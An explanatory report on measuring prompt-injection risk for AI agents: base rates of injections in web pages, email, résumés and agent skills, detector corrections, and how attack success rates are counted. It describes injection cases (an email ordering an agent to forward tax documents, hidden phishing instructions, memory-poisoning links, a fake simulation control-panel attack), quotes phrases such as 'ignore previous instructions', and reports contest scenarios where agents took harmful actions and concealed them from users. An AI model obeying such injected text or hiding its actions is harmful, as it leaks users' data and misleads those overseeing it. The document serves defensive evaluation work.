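# Setting deployment thresholds for AI agents when a tiny fraction of inputs are adversarial

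## What is a deployment threshold, and why do rare attacks complicate it?

A deployment threshold is a level of measured performance that a system must reach before it goes into use. AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as a mailbox, a browser or a command line. Their threshold has to cover safety as well as competence, because an agent reads material that strangers wrote and then acts with its user's permissions. Nearly all of that material is harmless, but a very small share contains instructions meant to take over the agent.

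OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical case of an agent that can summarise its user's mail and also send mail. The user asks for the key points of the unread messages. One message, from an attacker, tells the agent to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. If the agent complies, the user may see nothing wrong on the screen.

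Indirect prompt injection, or injection for short, is text that an attacker places in content an agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of the user. In direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the system. The indirect form, as *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes it, involves three parties: a user with a legitimate task, the agent, and an outside source that the agent consults during the task but that has no authority to direct it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to the design of current agents, which generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and the task's data into one input.

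Two security companies found such emails in October 2026. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud that Sublime Security observed, in which text invisible to a human reader told any email agent to forward the message and its attachment. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda found hidden instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails but did not say how widespread the campaign was.

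### The release threshold and the alarm threshold

"Threshold" can refer to two different decisions here. The release threshold is the measured level of safety an agent must reach before a deployer lets it run with given permissions. It applies to the whole system, including those permissions, because they affect what harm a hijacked agent can do. A hijacked assistant that can only summarise may mislead its user, while one that can send mail may also leak the mailbox. Anthropic made a release decision of this kind in late 2025, when it opened its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to more subscribers, citing improvements in measured resistance to prompt injection. It added that even a 1% attack success rate is a meaningful risk.

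The alarm threshold applies to a detector that screens the agent's inputs. The detector scores each input and flags or blocks any that score above the threshold. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest built around a simulated email assistant much like the one above. The researchers calibrated each detector to flag fewer than 5% of harmless test messages. That limit is a choice about how to operate one component, and it doesn't determine whether anyone should release the assistant.

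The two decisions affect each other, because a detector that stops attacks can also keep the agent from completing ordinary tasks. *CT0* (2026), on a model built for cybersecurity, gives a small example using tasks from *AgentDojo* (2024), a public test suite in which agents handle simulated office, travel, messaging and banking work. Without a detector, the agent completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks, and 16 of 64 attacks succeeded. With one detector, it completed 13 tasks, and 4 attacks succeeded. With a different detector, it completed 22 tasks, and 2 attacks succeeded. A deployer who looked only at the attacks would find both detectors acceptable, although the first reduced the number of completed tasks by ten.

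### The quantities, in one table

The counts below are invented for illustration. A mail assistant receives ten million messages. A detector blocks the ones it flags, and the assistant reads the rest.

| | Attacks | Harmless messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged and blocked | 90 | 99,999 | 100,089 |
| Passed to the agent | 10 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,911 |
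| Agent does what the attacker wants | 2 | – | 2 |

The base rate, b, is the share of inputs that are attacks. If 100 of 10 million messages are attacks, b is 1 in 100,000 per message. The rate depends on whether an input is a message or a task. If each task summarises fifty messages, and attacks fall independently among them, about 1 task in 2,000 will include an attack, which is about fifty times the rate per message.

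The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, here 90 of 100,089, or about 0.09%, so more than 99.9% of the messages the detector blocks are harmless. The detection rate and false positive rate describe the detector at a given alarm threshold, but precision also depends on how common attacks are and falls sharply when they are rare.

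The attack success rate, s, is the share of attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. In the table, s is 2% when calculated over the 100 attacks sent and 20% when calculated over the 10 that reached the agent. Both figures are correct. The 2% figure measures the agent together with its safeguards (protections outside the model, such as the detector), and the 20% figure measures the agent against only the attacks that got past them.

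### What happens to the average

The usual way to grade an agent is by the share of tasks it gets right. Let u be its success rate on ordinary tasks, let b now be the base rate per task, and count an attacked task as a success whenever the attacker fails. Then

overall success = (1 − b) · u + b · (1 − s).

Suppose u is 90% and b is 1 in 100,000. An agent that resists every attack (s = 0) scores 90.0001%, while one that obeys every attacker (s = 100%) scores 89.9991%. The scores differ by only 0.001 percentage points because s is multiplied by b. A developer could offset that difference by raising ordinary task success by the same 0.001 points.

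A random sample would not reveal the difference either. Ten thousand tasks drawn from this traffic would contain 0.1 attacks on average, so about nine in ten such samples would contain none. The sampling error on the overall score would be around 0.3 percentage points, about 300 times the difference.

The formula slightly overstates success, since an agent can resist the attacker and still fail at the user's task. AgentDojo handles this by reporting three figures separately: benign utility (user tasks solved with no attack present), utility under attack (user tasks solved correctly despite an attack, with no harmful side effects) and attack success rate. Researchers sometimes combine these figures. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a defence at the boundary between an agent and the system it acts on, multiplies benign utility by (1 − s). In its AgentDojo results, the undefended agent has a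 benign utility of 82.7% and an attack success rate of 47.0%, for a combined score of 43.8%. The defended agent, at 85.1% and 2.7%, scores 82.8%. With the same figures and b = 1 in 100,000, the overall-success formula gives 82.7% and 85.1%, and only about 0.0004 percentage points of that gap come from security. The product shows the difference in security clearly, but it doesn't include the base rate, so it is the same whether attackers write one message in ten or one in a billion.

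An average failure rate also doesn't reflect severity, since a clumsy summary and a leaked tax return each count as one failed task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety violations out of its overall reliability score for agents, on the ground that an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine once averaged. It treats safety as a separate hard constraint. Injection should be treated the same way, although the paper's measurements cover natural variation and incidental faults, not attacks.

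### Average-case and worst-case requirements

An average-case requirement concerns performance over typical inputs, while a worst-case requirement concerns performance on the input an attacker would pick. Research on image classifiers made this distinction well before language models were given access to email. For example, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) contrasts average performance on general corruptions of an image with worst-case performance on small changes tailored to the classifier.

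In symbols, let x be a situation drawn from ordinary use and L(x) the loss when the agent handles it. The average-case quantity is the expected value of L(x). For the worst case, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a standard form, which in this notation is the expected value of

max L(x′), taken over every x′ that the attacker could make out of x.

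We still average over the user's tasks, which vary, but within each task we take the maximum over the attacker's choices of x′. For images, researchers usually limit x′ to small changes in the pixels, but an attacker can write anything in an email.

The average and the maximum need different kinds of measurement. As Carlini and colleagues point out, one can estimate the average by taking the mean of a few hundred or a few thousand sampled cases. No such procedure works for the maximum. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system will almost always look as if it never fails, even though someone who searches for the failure deliberately may find it in an afternoon.

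### Random faults and chosen attacks

Engineers in other fields set targets for very rare failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Using such a target assumes that failures occur at a roughly stable rate, which testing and service records can estimate. Random faults largely meet these assumptions because their distribution does not depend on what anyone has learned about the system's weak points.

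Injections lack this property. Imagine an agent that mishandles one phrasing in a million (the numbers are again invented). If 1,000 users each receive one randomly phrased message, the expected number of failures is 0.001. If an attacker finds the bad phrasing and sends it to the same 1,000 users, the expected number for the same agent is 1,000. These failures are also perfectly correlated, so averaging over more users offers no protection. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in practice. Emails that nobody had optimised succeeded against an assistant 0.67% of the time, while an attacker who could revise them succeeded in 96.7% of cases.

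Computer security has long treated attacks as different in kind from random failures. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, asked why protocols of only two to five messages so often have bugs, and answered that a hostile opponent can alter the messages at will. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasted Satan's computer with "Murphy's computer", which has to work despite random errors and mistakes. Unlike reliability engineering, which deals with such errors, security has to deal with an attacker who repeatedly arranges for the worst failure at the worst time.

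Attackers may also respond to the measurement itself. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The ranking becomes false if an attacker learns of it and picks the third entry, but the same ranking becomes true if the attacker is unsure what will work and picks whatever the defender rates most likely to succeed. Conventional risk assessment suits earthquakes because they do not respond to hazard maps. For an AI agent, b and s both depend partly on what attackers know and want, so they are not fixed properties that a large enough sample would reveal.

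### What a worst-case requirement can ask for

No current evidence suggests that a capable agent could meet a release threshold that allows no successful injections. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 participants found at least one successful attack against each of 13 leading models.

A more basic obstacle is that an agent sometimes cannot tell an attack from an honest request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The statement may be true or forged. If the agent cannot check, it sees the same text either way and must approve honest and forged requests with the same probability, p. Reducing s to zero on such emails therefore means refusing every honest request too. Grading by the average instead favors approval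 when most requests are honest. If a share b of these emails are forged, the expected share of correct decisions is (1 − b)·p + b·(1 − p), which rises with p whenever b is below one half. An agent tuned to that score would approve every refund as long as forgeries were in the minority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that their proof does not show that such indistinguishable pairs always exist. Cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, or a question to the user, can separate some of them.

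A usable worst-case requirement therefore has to specify the attacker. Carlini and colleagues call this specification a threat model and divide it into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In LLMail-Inject, for example, the attacker's goal was to make the mail assistant send a particular message. Participants knew how the defences worked, but not the system prompt or the exact name of the sending tool. They could submit emails repeatedly without penalty and learned which steps of each attempt had worked, but they never saw the assistant's replies. The same assistant would have a different s against an attacker with a single email and no feedback, so a release threshold that gives a number for s without describing the attacker lets the tester choose a weak one.

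## How much malicious content do agents meet in web pages, email and shared files?

The base rate has been measured broadly only on the public web, where roughly 8 pages in a million contain explicit instructions aimed at AI systems. For files, the best figures come from résumés, about 1% of which contain hidden text, and from agent add-ons, where estimates of the malicious share range from 0.16% to 12%. Nobody has published the share of ordinary email that contains an injection. A deployer can't use any of these numbers directly as b, because they measure different things and because agents don't read a random sample of pages, files or email.

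### Web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample held 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched it for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants, and found 27,860 candidates. They matched phrases because machine-learning detectors would have been too expensive at that scale.

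Many candidates came from tutorials, news articles or code samples about prompt injection. Two reviewers therefore grouped similar matches and judged whether the text functioned as an instruction to an automated reader or only discussed one. They accepted every match in an HTTP header (technical data that a server sends ahead of the page) on the ground that such phrases have no ordinary use there. In the end they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. The rates are

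9,676 / 1.2 billion ≈ 8 per million pages,

285 / 24.8 million ≈ 11 per million hosts.

The page rate and host rate differ because injections cluster by host. Hosts averaged 48 pages each in the sample, and affected hosts averaged 34 affected pages each, so the page rate is the host rate multiplied by 34/48. The gap is small here, but a few site operators could change it. One template, asking the reader to tell a story about some topic, appeared on 1,463 pages across only two hosts. If those two operators had removed it, the page rate would have fallen by as much as 15% and the host rate by less than 1%. For estimating how common the practice is, the sample is therefore closer to 285 observations, the number of affected hosts, than to 9,676, the number of affected pages.

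Site operators had placed the injections themselves on 7,491 of the 9,676 pages. Another 2,058 pages carried them in material that outsiders had supplied to a platform, such as job postings, and 127 carried them in comments and other user posts. This last group is perhaps the one that worries agent developers most, and it made up about one in nine million pages in this sample.

The purposes of the injections are mixed too. Khodayari and colleagues classified a larger set of 15,387 injections, including some they found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. One injection can have several purposes, so the rows below should not be added up.

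| What the text tries to do | Injections | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it output junk | 8,894 | 7,311 |
| Run harmful commands (a subset of the row above) | 157 | 141 |
| Stop reuse of personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 2,356 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 1,257 |
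| Extract secrets or system prompts | 13 | 10 |

How many of these are hostile depends on whose interests count. The researchers label disruption, promotion and extraction as offensive, which makes well over half of the set hostile. But a site owner who tells scrapers to return random numbers is trying to spoil a dataset, not to get into a user's mailbox. The two kinds most like the tax-document attack, harmful commands and the extraction of secrets, cover at most 151 pages. Even if all of them came from Common Crawl, they would be about one page in eight million.

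The researchers also tested whether models obey such text. They took 100 distinct injections, presented each page in four formats, and asked 13 models to summarise it. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models that received the page as plain text complied 8% of the time. Across all models, compliance was 0.2% when the input was the raw server response, partly because about a quarter of those runs ended in errors when the input was too long. None of the models had tools to misuse. The test measured how crude, mostly static web injections affect summaries, so its results can't be used to estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed against an agent.

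Google published a scan of Common Crawl in the same month, April 2026, using several monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. Its researchers first searched for common injection phrases. They then had Gemini, Google's language model, classify the intent of each suspicious passage and judge whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results. As in the other study, most initial matches were harmless writing about prompt injection.

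Some of the remaining cases were pranks, such as hidden text telling an assistant to change its tone. Others were guidance from site owners who wanted AI summaries to include relevant context. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them. Other sites tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. The malicious cases were attempts to steal data or destroy it, for example by deleting all the files on the user's machine. Google found little sophistication in either kind and saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

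Between November 2025 and February 2026 the malicious category grew by 32%. The scan came without a count or a rate, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Three months is also a short period from which to judge whether the growth will last. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a parallel search by the security company Forcepoint, which found more purposeful examples. One page contained a complete PayPal transaction with step-by-step instructions for agents able to make payments. Forcepoint also found the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling. Neither company found a sophisticated coordinated campaign.

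Both scans start from known phrases, so they miss attacks in new wording. They would also miss the forged refund approval discussed earlier, since it contains a false statement and no suspicious command. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections try to override the model's task outright, but their search was built largely on override phrases and so would mostly find overrides. They also list non-English text, obfuscated text and instructions inside images among the things their method may miss.

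Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling, which excludes webmail, customer portals, company workspaces and most social media. A hostile site can also show its injection only to visitors that look like AI agents and serve Common Crawl's crawler a clean page. Because these omissions lower the estimate, 8 per million is a lower bound for explicit text injections on crawlable pages, and nobody knows how much higher the true rate is.

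### Email

For email, companies have published counts and individual cases, but the detection methods behind such counts can flag messages that aren't attacks. Microsoft (2026) built a signature to detect "ASCII smuggling", in which a writer encodes instructions in Unicode characters that most screens do not display but a language model can process. The first version also flagged the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After the researchers excluded those emojis, most of the remaining hits were by-products of mail-security systems and test messages from other researchers.

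On 8 February 2026 the signature matched roughly 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and at its peak it matched over 2.3 million a day. Microsoft sampled the flagged messages and found no instructions to an AI. A phishing campaign was putting a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" to evade keyword filters. Treating every flagged message as a prompt injection would therefore have wrongly suggested millions of attacks on AI assistants.

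In February, Microsoft (2026) had described a different practice, which it called AI recommendation poisoning. Companies were distributing links that open an AI assistant with a prefilled prompt, written to plant a lasting recommendation in the assistant's memory. Over 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in email traffic, Microsoft identified 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. Without counts of the messages containing these links and of all messages reviewed, these figures don't show how common the practice is. The links also differ from injection in the strict sense, because someone has to click one, and the assistant then receives the text as if the user had typed it.

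Most of the real prompt injections that security vendors find in email are aimed at AI security tools rather than assistants. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, write that almost all the injections their company, Sublime Security, had been seeing were meant to make these tools pass a malicious message as harmless. An assistant that reads such a message may ignore the instruction as irrelevant to its task, or may repeat the false verdict to its user.

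The larger collections of attack emails come from tests. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) uses 461,640 submissions to the LLMail-Inject contest. Participants wrote those emails as attacks, so the collection can't show how rare attacks are in a real inbox. Google also evaluates its defences for Gmail and Docs on simulated attacks (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). A real rate may become available, since Microsoft began rolling out a separate detection label for prompt-injection email in Defender in July 2026. A mail provider could use such a label to calculate what share of messages contain injections.

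Figures for ordinary phishing are plentiful, but they count messages written to deceive people. KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* (2026) relays Microsoft's count for that quarter. For the previous quarter, Microsoft reported about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks, in which a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier. Some of these messages may also deceive an agent, and a few contain injections, but the totals don't show how many.

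### Shared files

The only large measurement for files covers résumés. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 of them from the recruitment company hireEZ. Its detector first finds text a person would not see, such as white letters on a white background or one-point type, then uses a language model to judge whether the hidden passage is an attempt at manipulation or a formatting accident. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.03%.

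Few of the flagged résumés contained explicit instructions, such as an order to recommend the candidate. The share was 9.5% in the more recent of the two datasets and 4.3% in the older one. The rest contained hidden keywords, such as lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Applying the two percentages to the counts gives about 139 résumés with explicit instructions, or roughly 1 in 1,400. This rate is about fourteen times lower than the headline figure, and it is more relevant to a deployer concerned about an agent following instructions in a document.

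In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the flagged share was already 0.6% to 0.8% before language models became common in hiring, because applicants used hidden keywords to game older search software. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% figure a conservative lower bound, but their checks do not establish that. They estimate that about 14% of the flags were false, which puts the confirmed share nearer 0.9%. To look for missed cases, they inspected 100 résumés that two detectors had both passed and found no hidden text. But if 3% of such résumés had contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would still have included none about one time in twenty. The check cannot exclude a true rate several times higher than 1%, nor does it show that the detector missed enough cases to offset its false alarms.

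Résumés are also unusual files because each author has a personal stake in how a machine reads them. No comparable measurement exists for contracts, spreadsheets, invoices or shared drives.

### Code repositories and agent add-ons

Agents that write software also read other people's repositories, including documentation, comments and bug reports. Nobody has published a rate of injections across that material. Researchers have measured a narrower class of content, skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that a user installs to give an agent a new ability.

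Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two registries that index public GitHub repositories. They used pattern matching and a language model to flag suspicious skills, ran those in isolated containers seeded with fake credentials, and manually reviewed the ones that misbehaved. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, did something similar with an April 2026 snapshot of ClawHub, another skill registry. They also cite earlier audits by the security companies Snyk and Koi Security.

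| Audit | Skills examined | Flagged as suspicious or insecure | Judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 4,287 (4.4%) | 157 (0.16%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 2,473 (3.7%) | 627 (0.95%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 1,467 (37%) | 76 (1.9%) |
| Koi Security | 2,857 | not given | 341 (12%) |

The values in the last column vary by a factor of about 75. The audits covered different registries at different times and used different tests of malice, and a few prolific publishers can dominate the count in any of them. In the ClawHub data, two publishers accounted for 88% of the malicious skills. Without those two, the rate would have been 0.11% instead of 0.95%. By mid-July the registry had removed everything they had published. Only 23 of the 627 malicious skills were still identifiable there, so a deployer in July could not have relied on a base rate measured in April.

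Many of these skills are closer to ordinary malware than to prompt injection. For example, a calculator skill whose script opens a back door does harm through its code, regardless of how the agent interprets the instructions. Liu and colleagues count the techniques separately, and their counts imply that 24 of the 157 malicious skills, or about 1 in 4,100 of all the skills they collected, tried to override the agent's instructions or safety limits. Others manipulated the agent more subtly, for instance by discouraging it from warning the user, so 24 is a minimum for the number of skills that attack through language.

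Their total is also a minimum. The researchers reviewed a tenth of the flagged but unconfirmed skills and judged 1.9% of that sample to be attacks that the containers had missed. At that rate, the whole group would add about 80 attacks to the total. Another 93% of the sample contained dormant triggers that had not fired within the 60-second test, and it is unclear what those would have done.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

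In every one of these studies the share of items flagged differed from the share that reviewers accepted. A deployer who runs a detector over live traffic will see only the flag rate and has to work back to b. The flags come from two sources, attacks that the detector catches and harmless inputs that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = b × detection rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate.

Solving for b gives

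b = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector flags 0.12% of messages, has a false positive rate of 0.1% and catches 80% of attacks. The base rate b is then 0.0002 / 0.799, or about 0.025% (1 message in 4,000). The raw flag rate is almost five times as high.

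The numerator subtracts one small number from another that is nearly equal, so a slight error in either changes the answer greatly. The next table keeps the flag rate at 0.12% and varies the other two inputs.

| False positive rate | Detection rate | Implied b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 80% | 0.038% |
| 0.10% | 80% | 0.025% |
| 0.11% | 80% | 0.013% |
| 0.12% | 80% | 0 |
| 0.13% | 80% | below zero |
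| 0.10% | 60% | 0.033% |
| 0.10% | 90% | 0.022% |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in the false positive rate lowers or raises the estimate by half, while a change of twenty points in the detection rate moves it by only a third. Measuring a false positive rate near 0.1% to within 0.01 points takes about 400,000 messages known to be harmless. If the tester draws them from live traffic without checking them, they contain the same share of attacks as the rest of the traffic, so the measured false positive rate equals the flag rate and the formula returns zero.

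A detector's false positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless text it is tested on. Hashmi and colleagues tested one of their detectors on harmless sentences containing words that often occur in attacks. It flagged 65.2% of them at first and 0.6% after training on similar examples. Neither figure would hold for a typical inbox, where few messages contain such words.

The ClawHub study shows that error rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. On a benchmark of 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, the scanner built by Zhao and colleagues caught an average of 95.2% of the malicious ones across five underlying language models. Its average accuracy of 85.6% implies that it also flagged about 24% of the harmless ones. On the real registry, it flagged only 3.7% of all skills. Putting these numbers into the formula gives an impossible base rate of minus 28%. The most likely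 explanation is that the benchmark's harmless skills looked far more suspicious than the average skill on ClawHub.

Reviewing the flagged items avoids most of this trouble. True detections are the flag rate multiplied by the precision, and they are also b multiplied by the detection rate, so

b = flag rate × precision / detection rate.

In the invented example, the precision is about 17%. By reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen flags, a tester could estimate that figure to within about 2.4 points, and therefore b to within about 14% of its value if the detection rate is right. Reviewing the flags takes far less work than assembling 400,000 clean messages, which explains why the web and add-on studies relied on people to confirm their findings.

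Reviewing flagged inputs can't reveal the attacks that the detector missed. Testers measure the detection rate on attacks they already know about, and if the detector catches 8% of the attacks in circulation instead of 80%, the true b is ten times the estimate. The web estimate depends on this unknown detection rate. If the 3,963 phrases catch half of all injections, 16 pages per million contain one, and if they catch a tenth, about 80 do.

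### From prevalence to exposure

Prevalence is the share of existing content that contains an injection. The quantity a deployer needs is exposure, the share of what a particular agent actually reads. The two would match if agents opened pages at random, but an agent opens what its user asks about, what a search engine ranks highly and what other pages link to. If w is the share of an agent's reading that comes from one kind of source, and b the base rate for that kind, then

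exposure = the sum of w × b over all kinds of source.

Suppose, with invented rates, that 90% of the pages an agent reads are on popular sites, where 1 page in a million carries an injection, and 10% are on job boards, where 200 in a million do. The agent would meet about 21 pages with injections per million it reads, more than two and a half times the measured average for the web, and nearly all of them would be on the job boards.

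Real rates vary by site. Khodayari and colleagues found injections less often on the 10,000 most popular domains and most often on those ranked between 100,000 and one million. Job listings and shopping sites had higher rates even among some of the more popular domains. An agent that checks the news therefore meets fewer injections than one that compares obscure suppliers.

Whether an injection reaches the model also depends on how the agent's tools process the page. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 Common Crawl injections (45%) were in HTTP headers, which many browsing tools discard before passing the page to the model. Text hidden in the body of a page is invisible to a person, but a tool that reduces the page to plain text may pass it to the model with nothing to distinguish it from visible text.

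If 8 in every million pages contain an injection, an agent that reads 20 unrelated pages per task would encounter one in about 1 task in 6,000. If all 20 pages come from one website, they are likely to be all clean or all affected, so the host rate gives a better estimate.

Email is the least like a random sample, because senders choose their recipients. To reach a particular company's assistant, an attacker needs only an address, so that company's exposure can be high in a week when the average across all mailboxes is close to zero. Attackers can also target the web pages that agents are likely to open.

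A developer could measure exposure directly from its agent's logs, but none has published such a figure. It would draw a random sample of completed tasks, run a detector over everything the agent read, have people review the flags, and report how often malicious content appeared per task and per type of source.

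## What does a published attack success rate measure?

A published attack success rate measures how well one set of attacks worked against one configuration of a model, and it can differ more than fiftyfold depending on what the tester counts. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which reports the developer's tests of the model at release, gives two results from the same coding test. Attackers succeeded in 0.56% of their attempts and in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). Both rates are correct, but quoting only the first makes the model look much safer than quoting only the second.

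### Attempts, scenarios and repeated tries

A scenario is one staged task, such as fixing a bug in a code repository, with a marked place for the attacker's text and a specific harmful action that the attacker wants. An attempt is one run of the agent with one version of that text. Suppose a test has N scenarios and n attempts at each, and that x successes occur in a given scenario. Then

attempt-level rate = (sum of x over all scenarios) / (N × n),

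scenario-level rate = (number of scenarios where x is at least 1) / N.

Success within k attempts is the probability that an attacker who may try k times succeeds at least once. A tester can estimate it from the same records. If k attempts are picked at random from the n recorded in a scenario, the chance that they include at least one success is

1 − C(n − x, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The tester calculates this for every scenario and takes the average. With k = 1 the result is the attempt-level rate, and with k = n it is the scenario-level rate, so all three metrics are points on a single curve that rises with the attacker's patience.

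In the computer-use test of Opus 5, the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Anthropic reports that 0.54% of attempts succeeded, which is 15 out of 2,800, and that attacks succeeded in only one scenario, so all 15 successes came from that scenario.

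| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt-level rate | 15 / 2,800 | 0.54% |
| Success within 15 attempts | 70% in one scenario, 0% in thirteen, averaged | 5.0% |
| Scenario-level rate (200 attempts each) | 1 / 14 | 7.1% |

The attempt-level rate in the coding test was almost the same, but the roughly 45 successes in 8,000 attempts were spread over 13 scenarios, with three or four in each. The computer-use result gives a developer one bad case to study, while the coding result suggests a slight weakness across a third of the tasks.

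The metric a deployer needs depends on the attacker. The attempt-level rate suits an attacker who sends one message and moves on, while scenario-level rates suit one who keeps trying against a known target. Scenario-level rates mean little without the number of attempts allowed. Anthropic's browser test allowed 10 attempts per scenario and the coding test allowed 200, so their scenario counts aren't directly comparable.

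The attempt-level and scenario-level rates can also move in opposite directions when a safeguard is added. In the July coding tests, Anthropic ran Claude Mythos 5 with and without probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. With the probes on, the attempt-level rate fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The probes probably did little for this model, and a few scattered successes fell in different scenarios on the second run. A scenario counts as broken even if only one of 200 attempts succeeds, so the scenario-level rate is sensitive to chance.

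### What counts as an attempt, and as a success

One of the largest sources of attack data is the contest mentioned earlier, in which participants broke all 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

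In the contest, 3.2% of attack attempts succeeded. Participants could read the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted 67,634 of their attempts. Dividing the successes by submissions instead would give a rate of 12.8%, four times as high. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, which is the better choice for estimating how often an attack works, since people rarely submit attacks they have just watched fail.

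The definition of success matters nearly as much. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program found that the agent had carried out the harmful action and a language model found that the agent's final reply hid this from the user. An agent that leaked a file and then mentioned it counted as having resisted. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the contest, about 16% of attempts produced the harmful action, and roughly half of those were also concealed, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. A deployer whose agent can send money would care about the 16%, because the money is gone whether or not the agent reports the transfer.

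The contest results show the same pattern as those for Opus 5. Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, yet participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. (The organisers excluded four trial-round scenarios from the results.) They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 when measured by attempts, but less than three times as vulnerable when measured by scenarios.

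Unlike Shade, the participants chose where to spend their effort. They could keep exploiting a weakness they had found, which raises the attempt-level rate, or keep attacking a scenario that never broke, which lowers it. The organisers removed exact duplicates but kept near copies. One family of 63 almost identical attacks, in which the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. Each of the 63 counts as a separate success, although they all used the same idea.

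Participants had advantages that most real attackers lack. They could see the conversation up to the point of the injection and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, and warn against reading them as measures of security in real deployments. "Upper bound" is perhaps too strong even for a single turn, since a longer or better-funded contest might have found more effective attacks. But the warning is sound, because the rates come from skilled and informed volunteers working on tasks that the organisers picked.

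### The k-attempt formula and why it overshoots

Later rounds of the contest supplied the attacks for a benchmark that several developers now use. Its first edition, from early 2026, had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Gray Swan selected the attacks because they worked on several models. For each model, the benchmark gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

When only the single-attempt figure s is available, a common shortcut is to assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. The chance that all k fail is then (1 − s)^k, so

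success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

The benchmark makes it possible to check the shortcut, using the figures in the Opus 5 system card.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15, measured | Within 15, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
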